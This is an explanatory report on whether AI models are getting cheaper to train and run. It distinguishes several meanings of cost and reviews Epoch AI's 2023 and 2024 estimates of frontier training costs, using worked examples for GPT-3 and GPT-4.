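# Whether AI models get cheaper to train and to run: the evidence on cost trends

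## What "the cost of AI" can mean

The cost of artificial intelligence (AI) includes what developers spend to build models and what developers and their customers spend to run them. For about a decade, the cost of training the largest models has risen, while the cost of reaching any given level of ability has fallen. Whether AI is getting cheaper therefore depends on which cost is measured. These trends affect who can build the most capable systems, who can afford to use them, and how soon abilities that only rich companies can produce today will spread to everyone else.

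### Training, running and the chips that do both

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Our World in Data, in *Scaling up* (2025), likens them to knobs that can be tweaked. Training adjusts these parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's computers work through an enormous body of text, predicting each next piece and adjusting the parameters to reduce the errors. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn in this stage to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The final training run is the run, or sequence of runs, that produces the released model.

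Inference, also called serving or deployment, means running the trained model to produce output. A developer trains a given model once, but inference costs money every time somebody asks the model a question.

Models process and generate text in tokens, chunks that are often part of a word. Three English words average about four tokens. Providers that sell access to a model usually bill by the token, at a higher rate for the text the model generates than for the text it is given.

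A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure training compute, the total work of training a model, in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Both numbers are so large that researchers write them with powers of ten. For example, 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar designs, such as Google's TPUs, which perform many operations at once. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of them. No chip sustains its theoretical top speed for long, because it has to wait for data from memory or from other chips, and sometimes another chip fails. Utilisation is the fraction of the top speed that a workload achieves. At 40% utilisation, the owner has paid for two and a half times the speed the workload gets.

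### Six costs that share a name

Debates about AI's cost tend to slide between six quantities.

| Quantity | What it counts | Who pays | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised training cost | The share of the hardware's value that the final training run uses up, plus energy where a study adds it | The developer | What one model cost to train, to set against what it earns |
| Acquisition cost | The up-front price of all the hardware that a training run needs | Whoever buys the chips: the developer or a cloud company | How much capital a newcomer must find |
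| Development cost | The final training run plus experiments, failed runs, evaluation and research staff | The developer | What it takes to create a model, starting from an idea |
| Price per token | The charge for each unit of text | The customer | How the rates of two providers, or two years, compare |
| Cost per task | The full bill for one completed piece of work | The customer | Whether AI is worth using for a job |
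| Total spending | Everything a company pays for in a period, across all its models and users | The company, and behind it its investors | How much money the business needs to keep going |

The acquisition cost and the amortised cost of training the same model can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory buys 3,000 chips at $25,000 each, an acquisition cost of $75 million, and expects to replace them after two years. Its final training run takes 100 days, about 14% of that time, so the run uses up about $10 million of the chips' value. That is its amortised training cost, leaving aside energy, servers and cables. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) recommends amortised cost for studying the economics of training and deploying models over a long period, and acquisition cost for judging the barrier to entry and the financial risk. In this example,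 a newcomer with $10 million could not have trained the model unless it could rent the chips.

If a developer rents its chips, a cloud company pays the $75 million and adds its own profit to the rent. Estimates based on public cloud prices therefore tend to be too high for developers that own their hardware. Studies also differ in how fast they write off the chips. The simplest method is to assume a fixed replacement time, but Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value at the rate at which hardware improves.

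Development cost is the figure that outsiders most often confuse with others. Our World in Data's chart *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) covers hardware and energy, but its notes describe the figure as "the cost of developing the AI system". The figure excludes researchers' salaries and failed experiments.

Even what counts as part of a training run has become hard to define. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up nearly all of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. (Epoch AI, a research organisation, is the main source of public estimates of AI's costs.) Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. A small model distilled from a large one can look expensive or nearly free, depending on whether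 all, some or none of the large model's cost is counted towards it.

The price per token is what a provider charges for running a model, which can differ from what running it costs the provider. The provider's spending on chips and electricity may be well below the price, or above it if the company is selling at a loss to win customers. The gap should be narrower for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because rival hosts can undercut each other on the same product.

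A low price per token does not guarantee a low bill either. Longer tasks take more tokens, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer usually pays for those tokens too. If the price per token halves but the model uses ten times as many tokens, the bill for the task rises fivefold.

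Total spending also depends on how many answers a company sells, so it can rise whether the cost of a single answer is rising, falling or flat. A company that halves its cost per answer and sells four times as many answers spends twice as much on answering. Epoch AI's overview page *The finances of AI* separates what it costs to train and run models from how much companies spend.

### Compute divided by compute per dollar

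One identity underlies the estimates of training cost:

training cost = training compute ÷ compute per dollar

Compute per dollar is the number of FLOP that a dollar's worth of hardware performs over its working life. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) breaks it down into three factors:

compute per dollar = price-performance × utilisation × replacement time

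Price-performance is a chip's top speed divided by its price. If the imaginary laboratory's chips have a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and cost $25,000 each, a dollar buys 4 × 10^10 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 1.6 × 10^10. The laboratory replaces its chips after two years, or about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, so a dollar's worth of chip performs about 10^18 FLOP in that time. The training run took about 10^25 FLOP, which at 10^18 FLOP per dollar comes to about $10 million, the same figure as in the earlier calculation based on calendar time.

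The calendar method requires the number of chips and the length of the run, which outsiders often cannot learn. They can more often work out the training compute, which is why the identity is so useful. However, any error in its inputs carries through to the cost estimate. If the laboratory had achieved 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the same run would have cost $20 million.

The same identity applies to changes in cost. If training compute grows tenfold while compute per dollar doubles, the cost rises fivefold. The cost of training therefore rises whenever compute grows faster than compute per dollar. Researchers often express such growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so growth of 0.5 OOM a year means growth of about 3.2 times a year. These units turn division into subtraction. In the example above, 1 OOM of growth in compute minus 0.3 OOM of growth in compute per dollar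 leaves 0.7 OOM of growth in cost.

Compute is easier to estimate than dollar cost, and Epoch AI says it helps to explain how abilities develop. Dollar estimates are still useful, it says, because they indicate how expensive a training run is in real economic terms and how much a developer is willing to spend. They also help to predict which organisations will be able to pay for the next run.

### The best model of the year and the price of matching it

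Most of the apparent contradictions about AI's cost arise because "the cost of training a model" can mean either the cost of training the year's best model or the cost of matching the ability of an earlier one. The second is called the fixed-performance cost.

Suppose the laboratory's $10 million model was the best of its year. Two years later, new chips provide twice as much compute per dollar, and better training methods reach the same ability with a fifth of the compute. Matching the old model now takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, or $1 million. The laboratory instead uses the new chips to train the best model of the new year, which takes 10^26 FLOP and costs $50 million. Over those two years, the cost of training the best model has risen fivefold, while the cost of reaching the old model's ability has fallen tenfold.

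Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how investment becomes performance in two steps. Hardware turns an investment *i*, in dollars, into a compute budget, *b* = *f*_h(*i*). Algorithms turn that budget into performance, *p* = *f*_a(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)), and it improves for a given investment whenever either function does. Algorithmic efficiency, which concerns *f*_a, is higher when less compute is needed to reach a given level of performance on the same hardware.

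This has two effects. The same performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the same money buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. In the example, the access effect is the drop from $10 million to $1 million. The performance effect is that a rival with $10 million to spend can now afford 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which with the better methods achieves as much as 10^26 FLOP did with the old ones. The best model becomes more expensive because the leading developers also raise their budgets.

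The two series measure different things. A frontier model is one of the most capable, or most compute-intensive, of its time, so a chart of frontier costs tracks a product that keeps changing. The $50 million model can presumably do things that no model could do two years earlier. A fixed-performance series tries to track the cost of the same product over time. It usually does this by comparing models with the same score on a benchmark (a standard test), but two models with equal scores may not be equally useful in an office. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which they define as a hard metric, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, which they consider harder to quantify.

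The same distinction applies to the cost of using AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of a given level of performance on benchmarks. A firm that uses the newest and strongest model for every job pays whatever that model costs at the time.

### Why most figures are estimates

Developers rarely publish what their models cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including the compute for the final training run, the compute with research and development included, and the cost of building the model. Training compute was among the topics the companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain some of that fall, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example,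 disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The motive is largely competition, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that publishing such data would have some downside for the company and said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a laboratory allocates its compute, which would help outsiders break down a company's total spending.

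In the meantime, outsiders estimate the numbers. Under Epoch AI's rules, which appear on Our World in Data's page *Notable AI models*, researchers prefer a developer's own figure for training compute. Failing that, they count operations from the model's design and training data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and assumed utilisation. As a last resort, they compare the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. They give each estimate a margin meant to contain the true figure nine times in ten: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Cost is proportional to compute, so the same margin applies to cost. A "likely" estimate of $10 million could mean $1 million to $100 million, and uncertainty about what the developer paid for its chips adds to that range.

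Trends in cost are more reliable than single estimates, because if a researcher assumes the same wrong utilisation for every model, each cost is off by the same factor and the growth rate does not change. Gaps in the data are more worrying when they cluster in time, as they do here. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models.

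The evidence on training costs comes from estimates based on compute and chip prices, more detailed reconstructions of spending on hardware, cloud rental and salaries, company accounts, and old forecasts for dates that have now passed. Developers who repeat an earlier result for less money also provide evidence on the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. The evidence on running costs comes from engineering calculations of serving cost, price lists matched to benchmark scores, and the bills for whole tasks.

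## Estimates from training compute and chip prices: Epoch's 2023 report

In a January 2023 report for Epoch AI, Ben Cottier estimated the dollar cost of the final training run for each of 124 machine-learning systems from 2009 to 2022. The cost roughly tripled every year across all the systems, but grew by only about 60% a year among those that used exceptionally large amounts of compute. Over a decade, the faster rate multiplies the cost by about 80,000 and the slower one by 100. Later evidence fits the faster rate better, even for the largest models. The slower rate had seemed more relevant to who can afford to compete, because it described the most expensive models.

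### From compute to dollars

Cottier divided each system's training compute by compute per dollar, which is price-performance × utilisation × replacement time. For every system, Cottier set utilisation at 35%, halfway between rules of thumb of 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, and assumed that developers replace their chips after two years. On these assumptions, a chip that offers one FLOP per second per dollar of its price performs about 2.2 × 10^7 FLOP per dollar before its owner replaces it.

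The compute figures came from the database behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). The database covers "milestone" systems, which had to advance the state of the art and show some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onwards were too recent to have gathered many citations, so the researchers chose those by judgement. Cottier treated the compute estimates as correct, though two ways of estimating the same system's compute can differ by a factor of 1.7.

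The remaining input is price-performance, which Cottier obtained in two ways. Method 1, the trend-line method, uses the average price-performance of all GPUs on the system's publication date, regardless of which chips the developer used. That average comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), a study of 470 GPU models that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval: 2.24 to 2.72), growing by 0.12 OOM, or about a third, each year. Speed here is for 32-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 32 binary digits.

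The trend-line method works for any system with a compute estimate, so it covers all 124. But its assumptions cannot be literally true, because developers buy their chips months or years before they publish. Price-performance also improves in jumps, when a new chip goes on sale, and a laboratory may be using an old one.

Method 2, the actual-chip method, divides the top speed of the chip the developer used by a price reported close to the chip's release. Cottier found hardware details in the publications for 78 of the 124 systems, and the method covers only the 48 of those that used NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA does not publish list prices for its data-centre chips, so the prices come from press releases, news articles and experts' guesses.

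### GPT-3 by both methods

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, after training it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP on NVIDIA V100 chips. A V100 has a listed top speed of 1.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Cottier priced it at about $9,030 in 2020 dollars. The trend line was at about 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar in 2017 and roughly twice that when GPT-3 came out.

| Step | Trend-line method | Actual-chip method |
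|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second per dollar | 2.0 × 10^10 | 1.24 × 10^10 |
| FLOP per dollar, at 35% utilisation over two years | 4.4 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^17 |
| Cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.7 million | $1.1 million |

The actual-chip figure is higher because NVIDIA charges a large premium for data-centre chips. On average, the data-centre chips in Epoch AI's sample offered about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the trend line. Part of the premium pays for fast links between chips, which matter a great deal in training but are not measured by FLOP per second. Across the 48 systems, the actual-chip method gave costs about twice as high as the trend-line method.

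The two results for GPT-3 would be much further apart if both methods counted the same kind of arithmetic. The trend line tracks 32-bit speed. For the V100, Cottier used the chip's fastest mode, which mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, because it was the best mode a developer could have used. The V100's ordinary 32-bit speed is an eighth of that, and using it at the same utilisation would have raised the GPT-3 estimate to about $9 million. The results are closer because the V100's high price raises the estimate while its fast mode lowers it.

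Neither method includes the cost of electricity. To check the effect, Cottier took a published estimate that GPT-3's training used 1,287 megawatt-hours, including the data centre's overheads, and multiplied it by the average American price in 2020 of about $0.13 per kilowatt-hour. The result, about $167,000, is 15% of the higher hardware estimate or 24% of the lower one. This single example suggests that leaving out energy does not distort the estimates much.

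### How fast the cost grew

Cottier estimated the growth rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time. The 90% intervals come from repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two.

| Systems | Method | Number of systems | Growth, OOM a year (90% interval) | Growth, times a year (90% interval) |
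|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Trend line | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
| All | Actual chip | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 2.8 (2.2 to 3.3) |
| All | Weighted blend of both | – | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | 3.1 (2.3 to 3.6) |
| Large-scale | Trend line | 25 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.5) |
| Large-scale | Actual chip | 6 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.5) |

Subtracting the growth in price-performance from the growth in training compute gives nearly the same rate of cost growth as the regression on all systems. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew by 0.7 OOM a year between 2010 and 2022. Subtracting 0.12 OOM a year for better price-performance leaves 0.58, compared with the regression's 0.51. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because the 5.6-month doubling time behind the 0.7 figure works out at 0.65 OOM a year, which leaves 0.53. Cottier thought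 that small differences between the two sets of systems could explain the rest.

This agreement checks the arithmetic but adds no evidence, because the trend-line method divides each system's compute by a smoothly rising line, so its growth rate has to equal the growth of compute minus the slope of that line. The subtraction does separate the effect of higher spending from that of better hardware. Better price-performance accounted for less than a fifth of the 0.65 OOM of yearly growth in compute, and higher spending accounted for the rest. Epoch AI's page on compute growth since 2010 also attributes most of the growth to higher spending.

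When Cottier applied the trend line to the same 48 systems used in the actual-chip method, costs again grew by 0.44 OOM a year. The gap between 0.51 and 0.44 therefore comes from which systems are in the sample. Using real chips and prices raised the cost estimates by a roughly constant factor but didn't change their growth rate, so the actual-chip method is not an independent test of the trend line's growth rate.

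The trend-line rate also varied less when Cottier changed the dates, staying between 0.44 and 0.58 OOM a year over four periods. The actual-chip rate was 0.84 OOM a year before September 2015, based on only nine systems, and 0.35 afterward. The intervals around those two estimates do not overlap.

### Does the chip trend matter?

The estimates so far depend on price-performance improving by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and there are reasons to doubt that trend. Researchers commonly used only 26 of the 470 GPU models for machine learning. The price-performance of those 26 doubled every 2.07 years, though Epoch AI suspected that this was partly because laboratories had switched to better chips. For the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

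In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues criticise earlier studies for giving much weight to chips that hardly anyone uses and for mishandling the special circuits that speed up AI arithmetic. They studied only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, through 2025. Among the fastest of these, speed doubled every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, while release prices doubled about every five years. Subtracting the growth in price from the growth in speed gives a rough estimate of price-performance growth of 0.12 OOM a year for 32-bit arithmetic, which happens to match the old trend exactly, and 0.15 for 16-bit.

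These disputes barely affect the cost trend, which depends far more on which systems are included. At 0.15 OOM a year instead of 0.12, the growth in cost for all systems falls from 0.51 to 0.48 OOM a year, or from a factor of 3.2 to 3.0.

"All systems" is an awkward group for judging the cost of the best models because it mixes small university experiments with corporate flagships. On the fitted line, the average system cost two cents in 2009 and $80,000 in 2022. The most expensive system in the data, Google's mathematical language model Minerva, cost an estimated $3.27 million. The rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year therefore describes how spending on a typical notable project grew. Epoch AI needed a separate group of very large systems to study the frontier, and had difficulty with that group.

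### The AlphaGo problem

Cottier took the definition of a large-scale system from Sevilla and colleagues. They had noticed a group of systems from late 2015 onwards that used unusually large amounts of compute, marked them by eye, and then looked for a rule that would select the same ones. Their rule required a system's compute, on a logarithmic scale, to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. Cottier added five newer systems to theirs, also chosen by eye, for a total of 25. The cost of these systems grew by 0.24 or 0.25 OOM a year before rounding.

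Two of the early members, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are extreme. Both were programs for playing the board game Go, which the AI laboratory DeepMind unveiled in 2017. They learned largely by playing simulated games, and generating those games took most of their compute. Cottier estimated the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $1.5 million, about 5,000 times the trend for its date. No system in the data exceeded that cost for about four years. PaLM, one of the Google language models that eventually did, was only 50 times the trend.

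High costs at the start of a series make its trend line flatter. Between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and Minerva in June 2022, the record cost a little more than doubled, growing about 1.2 times a year. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Minerva, the same method gives growth of 2.1 times a year. Each rate comes from only two models, which is too few to establish a trend, but comparing the rates gives an idea of how much the result depends on where the series begins.

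The actual-chip method also gave 0.2 OOM a year, but its sample has only six systems, and Cottier advised readers not to rely on the result. The sample contains no AlphaGo systems, because DeepMind trained them on Google's TPUs, but it begins with another outlier, GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016 with an estimated cost of $300,000. The most expensive NVIDIA-trained system, Megatron-Turing NLG, cost an estimated $3.0 million about five years later. A tenfold rise in five years is 0.2 OOM a year, so the two ends of the series alone are enough to produce the result.

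The report's summary table also seems to contain a mistake. It shows the fitted cost of these six systems rising from $200 to $70,000. Those figures are far below the estimates for GNMT and Megatron-Turing NLG. The rise would also mean growth of about 0.45 OOM a year, more than twice the rate in the same row.

Cottier knew about the outliers, and recognised that spending on large systems could not grow so much more slowly than spending on all systems for long, or ordinary systems would overtake the large ones. But Cottier thought this only made the future more uncertain and did not undermine the finding that spending on the largest systems had grown more slowly. The slower rate helped make the report's best-guess date for a single training run costing 1% of American GDP later.

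### Was the slowdown real?

Sevilla and colleagues had already tested how AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero affected the compute trend, using the systems that set a new record for training compute between 2016 and 2022. With the two systems included, the record doubled every 8.5 months according to their table, but about once a year according to their text. Without them, it doubled every 7.5 months, and the trend line fitted the data much better. When they tried lower thresholds for what counts as large-scale, the growth rate stayed between 0.3 and 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

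That second test was less reassuring than it looked, because every threshold selected models by their distance from the trend. A later study by Cottier and several co-authors compared this rule with others and found that its result was the exception. Cottier and colleagues say the rule sets an artificially flat floor. It excludes many earlier models, so the remaining ones show less growth. The study instead counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Its estimate of 2.4 times a year falls between the two rates from 2023.

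Epoch AI had made the same switch in an update on training compute, with data up to May 2024. On the same data for 2010 to 2024, the estimated growth in compute is 3.7 times a year under the old rule and 5.3 times a year under the top-ten rule, so the difference is due to the rule alone.

Growth still slowed around 2018 under the new rule. After that, frontier compute grew by 3.3 times a year with the two AlphaGo systems in the data and by 4.2 times without them. The large-scale systems in Sevilla and colleagues' data grew by only about 2.3 times a year between 2016 and 2022. Subtracting 0.12 OOM a year for price-performance from the newer compute rates gives cost growth of roughly 2.5 and 3.2 times a year. Even the lower rate, which includes AlphaGo, is well above the 1.6 times a year in the 2023 report. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the AlphaGo systems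 caused only part of the distortion and the selection rule caused much of the rest.

GPT-4's estimated training compute also fits growth of 4 times a year better than growth of 2.3 times. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If training compute had then grown 2.3 times a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much. Growth of 4 times a year would have led to about 10^25 FLOP, half Epoch's estimate.

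So growth at the frontier slowed, but by much less than the 2023 report suggested. Nobody has established why. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it, but that beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues had listed other possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, budget limits, and large models that companies never disclosed. They also said the slowdown they found might be noise.

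Current figures are closer to the report's rate for all systems. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. It also reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 0.17 OOM a year since 2023. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as the 2023 report did, gives cost growth of 0.53 OOM a year, or 3.4 times, which is close to the reported 3.5.

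### How far to trust the dollar figures

The individual dollar estimates in the 2023 report are much less reliable than its growth rates. Other estimates for the same systems were usually several times higher. For GPT-3, the cloud company Lambda had calculated $4.6 million, compared with Cottier's $1.1 million. Almost all of the difference comes from utilisation, which Lambda assumed was 25% and Cottier 35%, and from the hourly price of each V100. Lambda used its own rental price of $1.50, while Cottier spread the purchase price over two years, which comes to $0.52 an hour.

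Estimates based on cloud prices, such as Lambda's, are probably too high for a developer that owns its chips, but in some cases this does not explain the whole gap between them and Epoch AI's estimates. Outside estimates of PaLM's training cost ranged from $9.2 million to $23.1 million. Google was then offering a 55% discount to cloud customers who committed to three years, which would lower the highest estimate to $10.4 million, still well above Epoch AI's trend-line figure of $3.2 million.

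The data's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, $1.5 million, is worse. An outside estimate put the cost at $35 million, and Cottier thought the true figure was probably at least half of that, or more than ten times the figure in the data. The simulated games ran on Google's first TPUs, and the average price of GPUs is a poor guide to what those chips cost. If Cottier was right, AlphaGo Zero, the outlier that skewed the large-scale trend, was even further from the other systems than it appeared.

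Cottier also tried to add up the errors in the actual-chip method. Large buyers probably negotiate discounts, and chips lose value between their release and their use. Together, these would bring the true cost down to about 46% of the estimate. But some developers rented their chips at a higher price, and the method leaves out electricity and the switches and cables that connect the chips. Accounting for these would double the cost. The two corrections almost cancel out, which surprised Cottier, but several of the adjustments behind them were guesses. Given the higher estimates from elsewhere, Cottier judged overall that true costs were about twice the actual-chip figures, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 10 times.

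Errors that change over time would distort the growth rates too. The method assumes a constant utilisation of 35%. If utilisation had in fact doubled between 2009 and 2022, the method would overstate the yearly growth in cost by about 0.02 OOM, which is tolerable. Discounts that became larger as orders grew would also make it overstate growth, but Cottier had no data on them.

The sample has gaps that cannot be corrected for. At least 25 of the 124 systems ran on TPUs, so the actual-chip method leaves out many flagship systems from Google and DeepMind, which were among the biggest spenders. Neither method includes systems that companies kept secret.

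The report also covers only the compute for the final training run, leaving out researchers' pay, experiments, failed runs and data preparation. Its growth rates would apply to the full cost of developing a model only if these other costs had grown at the same rate, which this method cannot test. Epoch AI now directs readers of the report to its later study of frontier models, which includes the cost of servers and networks as well as chips. For a few models, the later study also includes the cost of staff and experiments.

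## Estimates from hardware purchases, cloud rents and staff: Epoch's 2024 study

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the 2023 report, found that the cost of training frontier models had grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. The study priced the models in three ways. It estimated the value the developer's hardware lost during the final training run, plus the cost of electricity. It also estimated what the same computing time would have cost to rent. For four models, it added the cost of experiments and staff.

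The growth rate is nearly the same whether the hardware is owned or rented, but the dollar figures depend heavily on what they include. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost only about $40 million and the whole development effort well over $100 million.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

To price hardware that a developer owns, the researchers started with the earliest price they could find for the chip and added the cost of the equipment around it. The rest of an NVIDIA server, including NVIDIA's markup, raised the price per chip by 54% to 69% in the three generations they could check. They assumed that the switches and cables joining the servers into a cluster made up 19% of the total cost. The 2023 report had counted only the chip.

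They then assumed that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve. The speed that a dollar buys had grown by 0.14 OOM, or 38%, a year among GPUs used for machine learning. A year-old chip is therefore worth 1/1.38, or 72%, of its original price. The calculation has two steps:

value at the start of training = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)

amortised hardware cost = value at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

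The 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the same yearly rate expressed as continuous decay. A chip's age is measured from 90 days after it went on sale, to allow for delivery. The second step treats the loss as steady throughout the run, which slightly overstates it. For a year-long run, the formula gives a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%.

GPT-4 is an example of how $800 million becomes $40 million. OpenAI trained it on NVIDIA's A100 chips and finished in August 2022. The company has not published the size of the cluster, but leaked accounts put it at about 25,000 chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the run at 90 to 100 days, and the table uses 95.

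| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one A100 in 2020 | | $15,000 |
| With its share of the server | × 1.66 | $24,900 |
| With networking, at 19% of the total | ÷ 0.81 | $30,700 |
| Acquisition cost of the cluster | × 25,000 | $770 million |
| Value when training began, at age 1.75 years | × 0.57 | $440 million |
| Value lost over 95 days (0.26 years) | × 0.32 × 0.26 | $37 million |
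| Energy | about 38 million kilowatt-hours at $0.08 | $3 million |
| Amortised cost, with energy | | $40 million |

The study rounds the acquisition cost to $800 million. The energy line is based on servers drawing 75% of their maximum power on average, with cooling and power distribution adding 10%, as the researchers assumed for data centres run by the largest technology companies. The number of chips is also plausible, because 25,000 A100s could have performed GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days by running at about 33% of their top speed.

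By this estimate, the hardware had lost about $330 million of its value before the run began and was still worth about $400 million when it ended. GPT-4's estimated cost includes neither amount. That makes sense if the owner used the cluster for other work before and after the run. If the chips had sat idle until the run began, or the owner had bought them only shortly before, the $40 million estimate would be too low.

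The market price of the A100 also fell more slowly than the formula implies. The study's data include a price of $12,500 in 2022, while the formula gives a value of about $8,500 when training began. Chip prices depend on demand as well as on how good the alternatives are, and demand for AI chips was strong. Using the 2022 price raises the hardware cost of the run from $37 million to about $54 million. Writing off the original purchase evenly over two years, as the 2023 report did, would raise it to about $100 million.

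The cost estimates depend only modestly on the depreciation rate. When the researchers lowered it from 0.14 to 0.10 OOM a year, the estimates fell by 15% on average, and when they raised it to 0.18, the estimates rose by 10%. Faster depreciation leaves the hardware worth less at the start of the run but makes it lose a larger share of that value during the run, and these effects partly offset each other. Neither change made much difference to the growth rate.

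### Google's chips have no price

Google trains its models on its own TPUs, which it rents out but has never sold, so the 2023 report's actual-chip method had to leave them out. The 2024 study made a low and a high estimate of what TPUs cost Google. The low one scaled down an estimate of what NVIDIA's H100 costs to manufacture, and the high one was the price a GPU of similar speed would have sold for. For the fourth-generation TPU, these were about $2,200 and $12,100. The study used their geometric mean (the square root of their product), about $5,200.

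That is roughly a third of the price of an A100, which is only slightly faster, so Google's models look cheap for their size. Epoch AI's table of costs lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind released in December 2023, at $30 million and GPT-4 at $40 million, even though Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much compute. Some of that saving is surely real, because Google does not pay NVIDIA's profit margin. But if each TPU cost Google the high figure instead of the middle one, Gemini Ultra would have cost well over $60 million, more than GPT-4.

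Given this uncertainty, Epoch is 90% confident that the true amortised cost of a model is between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate if it used GPUs, and between 0.2 and 5 times if it used TPUs. For GPT-4, the range is $12 million to $160 million, which includes the alternative figures of $54 million and $100 million. Acquisition costs do not depend on how long the run lasted or how fast the hardware lost value, and they are more certain, at least for GPUs, where the margin is a factor of two either way.

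### What renting would have cost

The simpler rental approach multiplies the number of chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly price, which already covers energy, networking and the building. For each model, the researchers used the price from the cloud provider its developer was most likely to use, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, at the available date nearest to when the developer would have obtained the hardware. They chose the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even though few training runs need chips for that long. Cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the public ones, and they judged the three-year rate closest to what developers pay.

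Cottier and colleagues found that, on average, the rental estimates were about twice as high as those for owned hardware. They prefer the lower estimates for frontier models because many developers own their hardware.

The developers of two models reported their costs, and in both cases the study's estimate for owned hardware was too low. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 by an international group of researchers, used about 1.16 million A100-hours. The study estimated its cost at $0.8 million with owned hardware and $2.0 million with rented hardware, or about $0.70 and $1.70 per chip-hour. The project's reported budget of about $3 million also covered experiments and smaller models. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, and that share of the budget is about $1.2 million.

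The other model was OPT-175B, which Meta built to try to replicate GPT-3. Its training log recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million, and the owned-hardware estimate was $0.7 million, about a third of the reported cost.

These checks are weaker than they look. BLOOM's developers described their budget as the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million of cloud computing, so the reported cost was partly a rental figure. Both models also cost a small fraction of what GPT-4 did. Still, the evidence suggests that $40 million for GPT-4 is more likely too low than too high, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates may be biased low.

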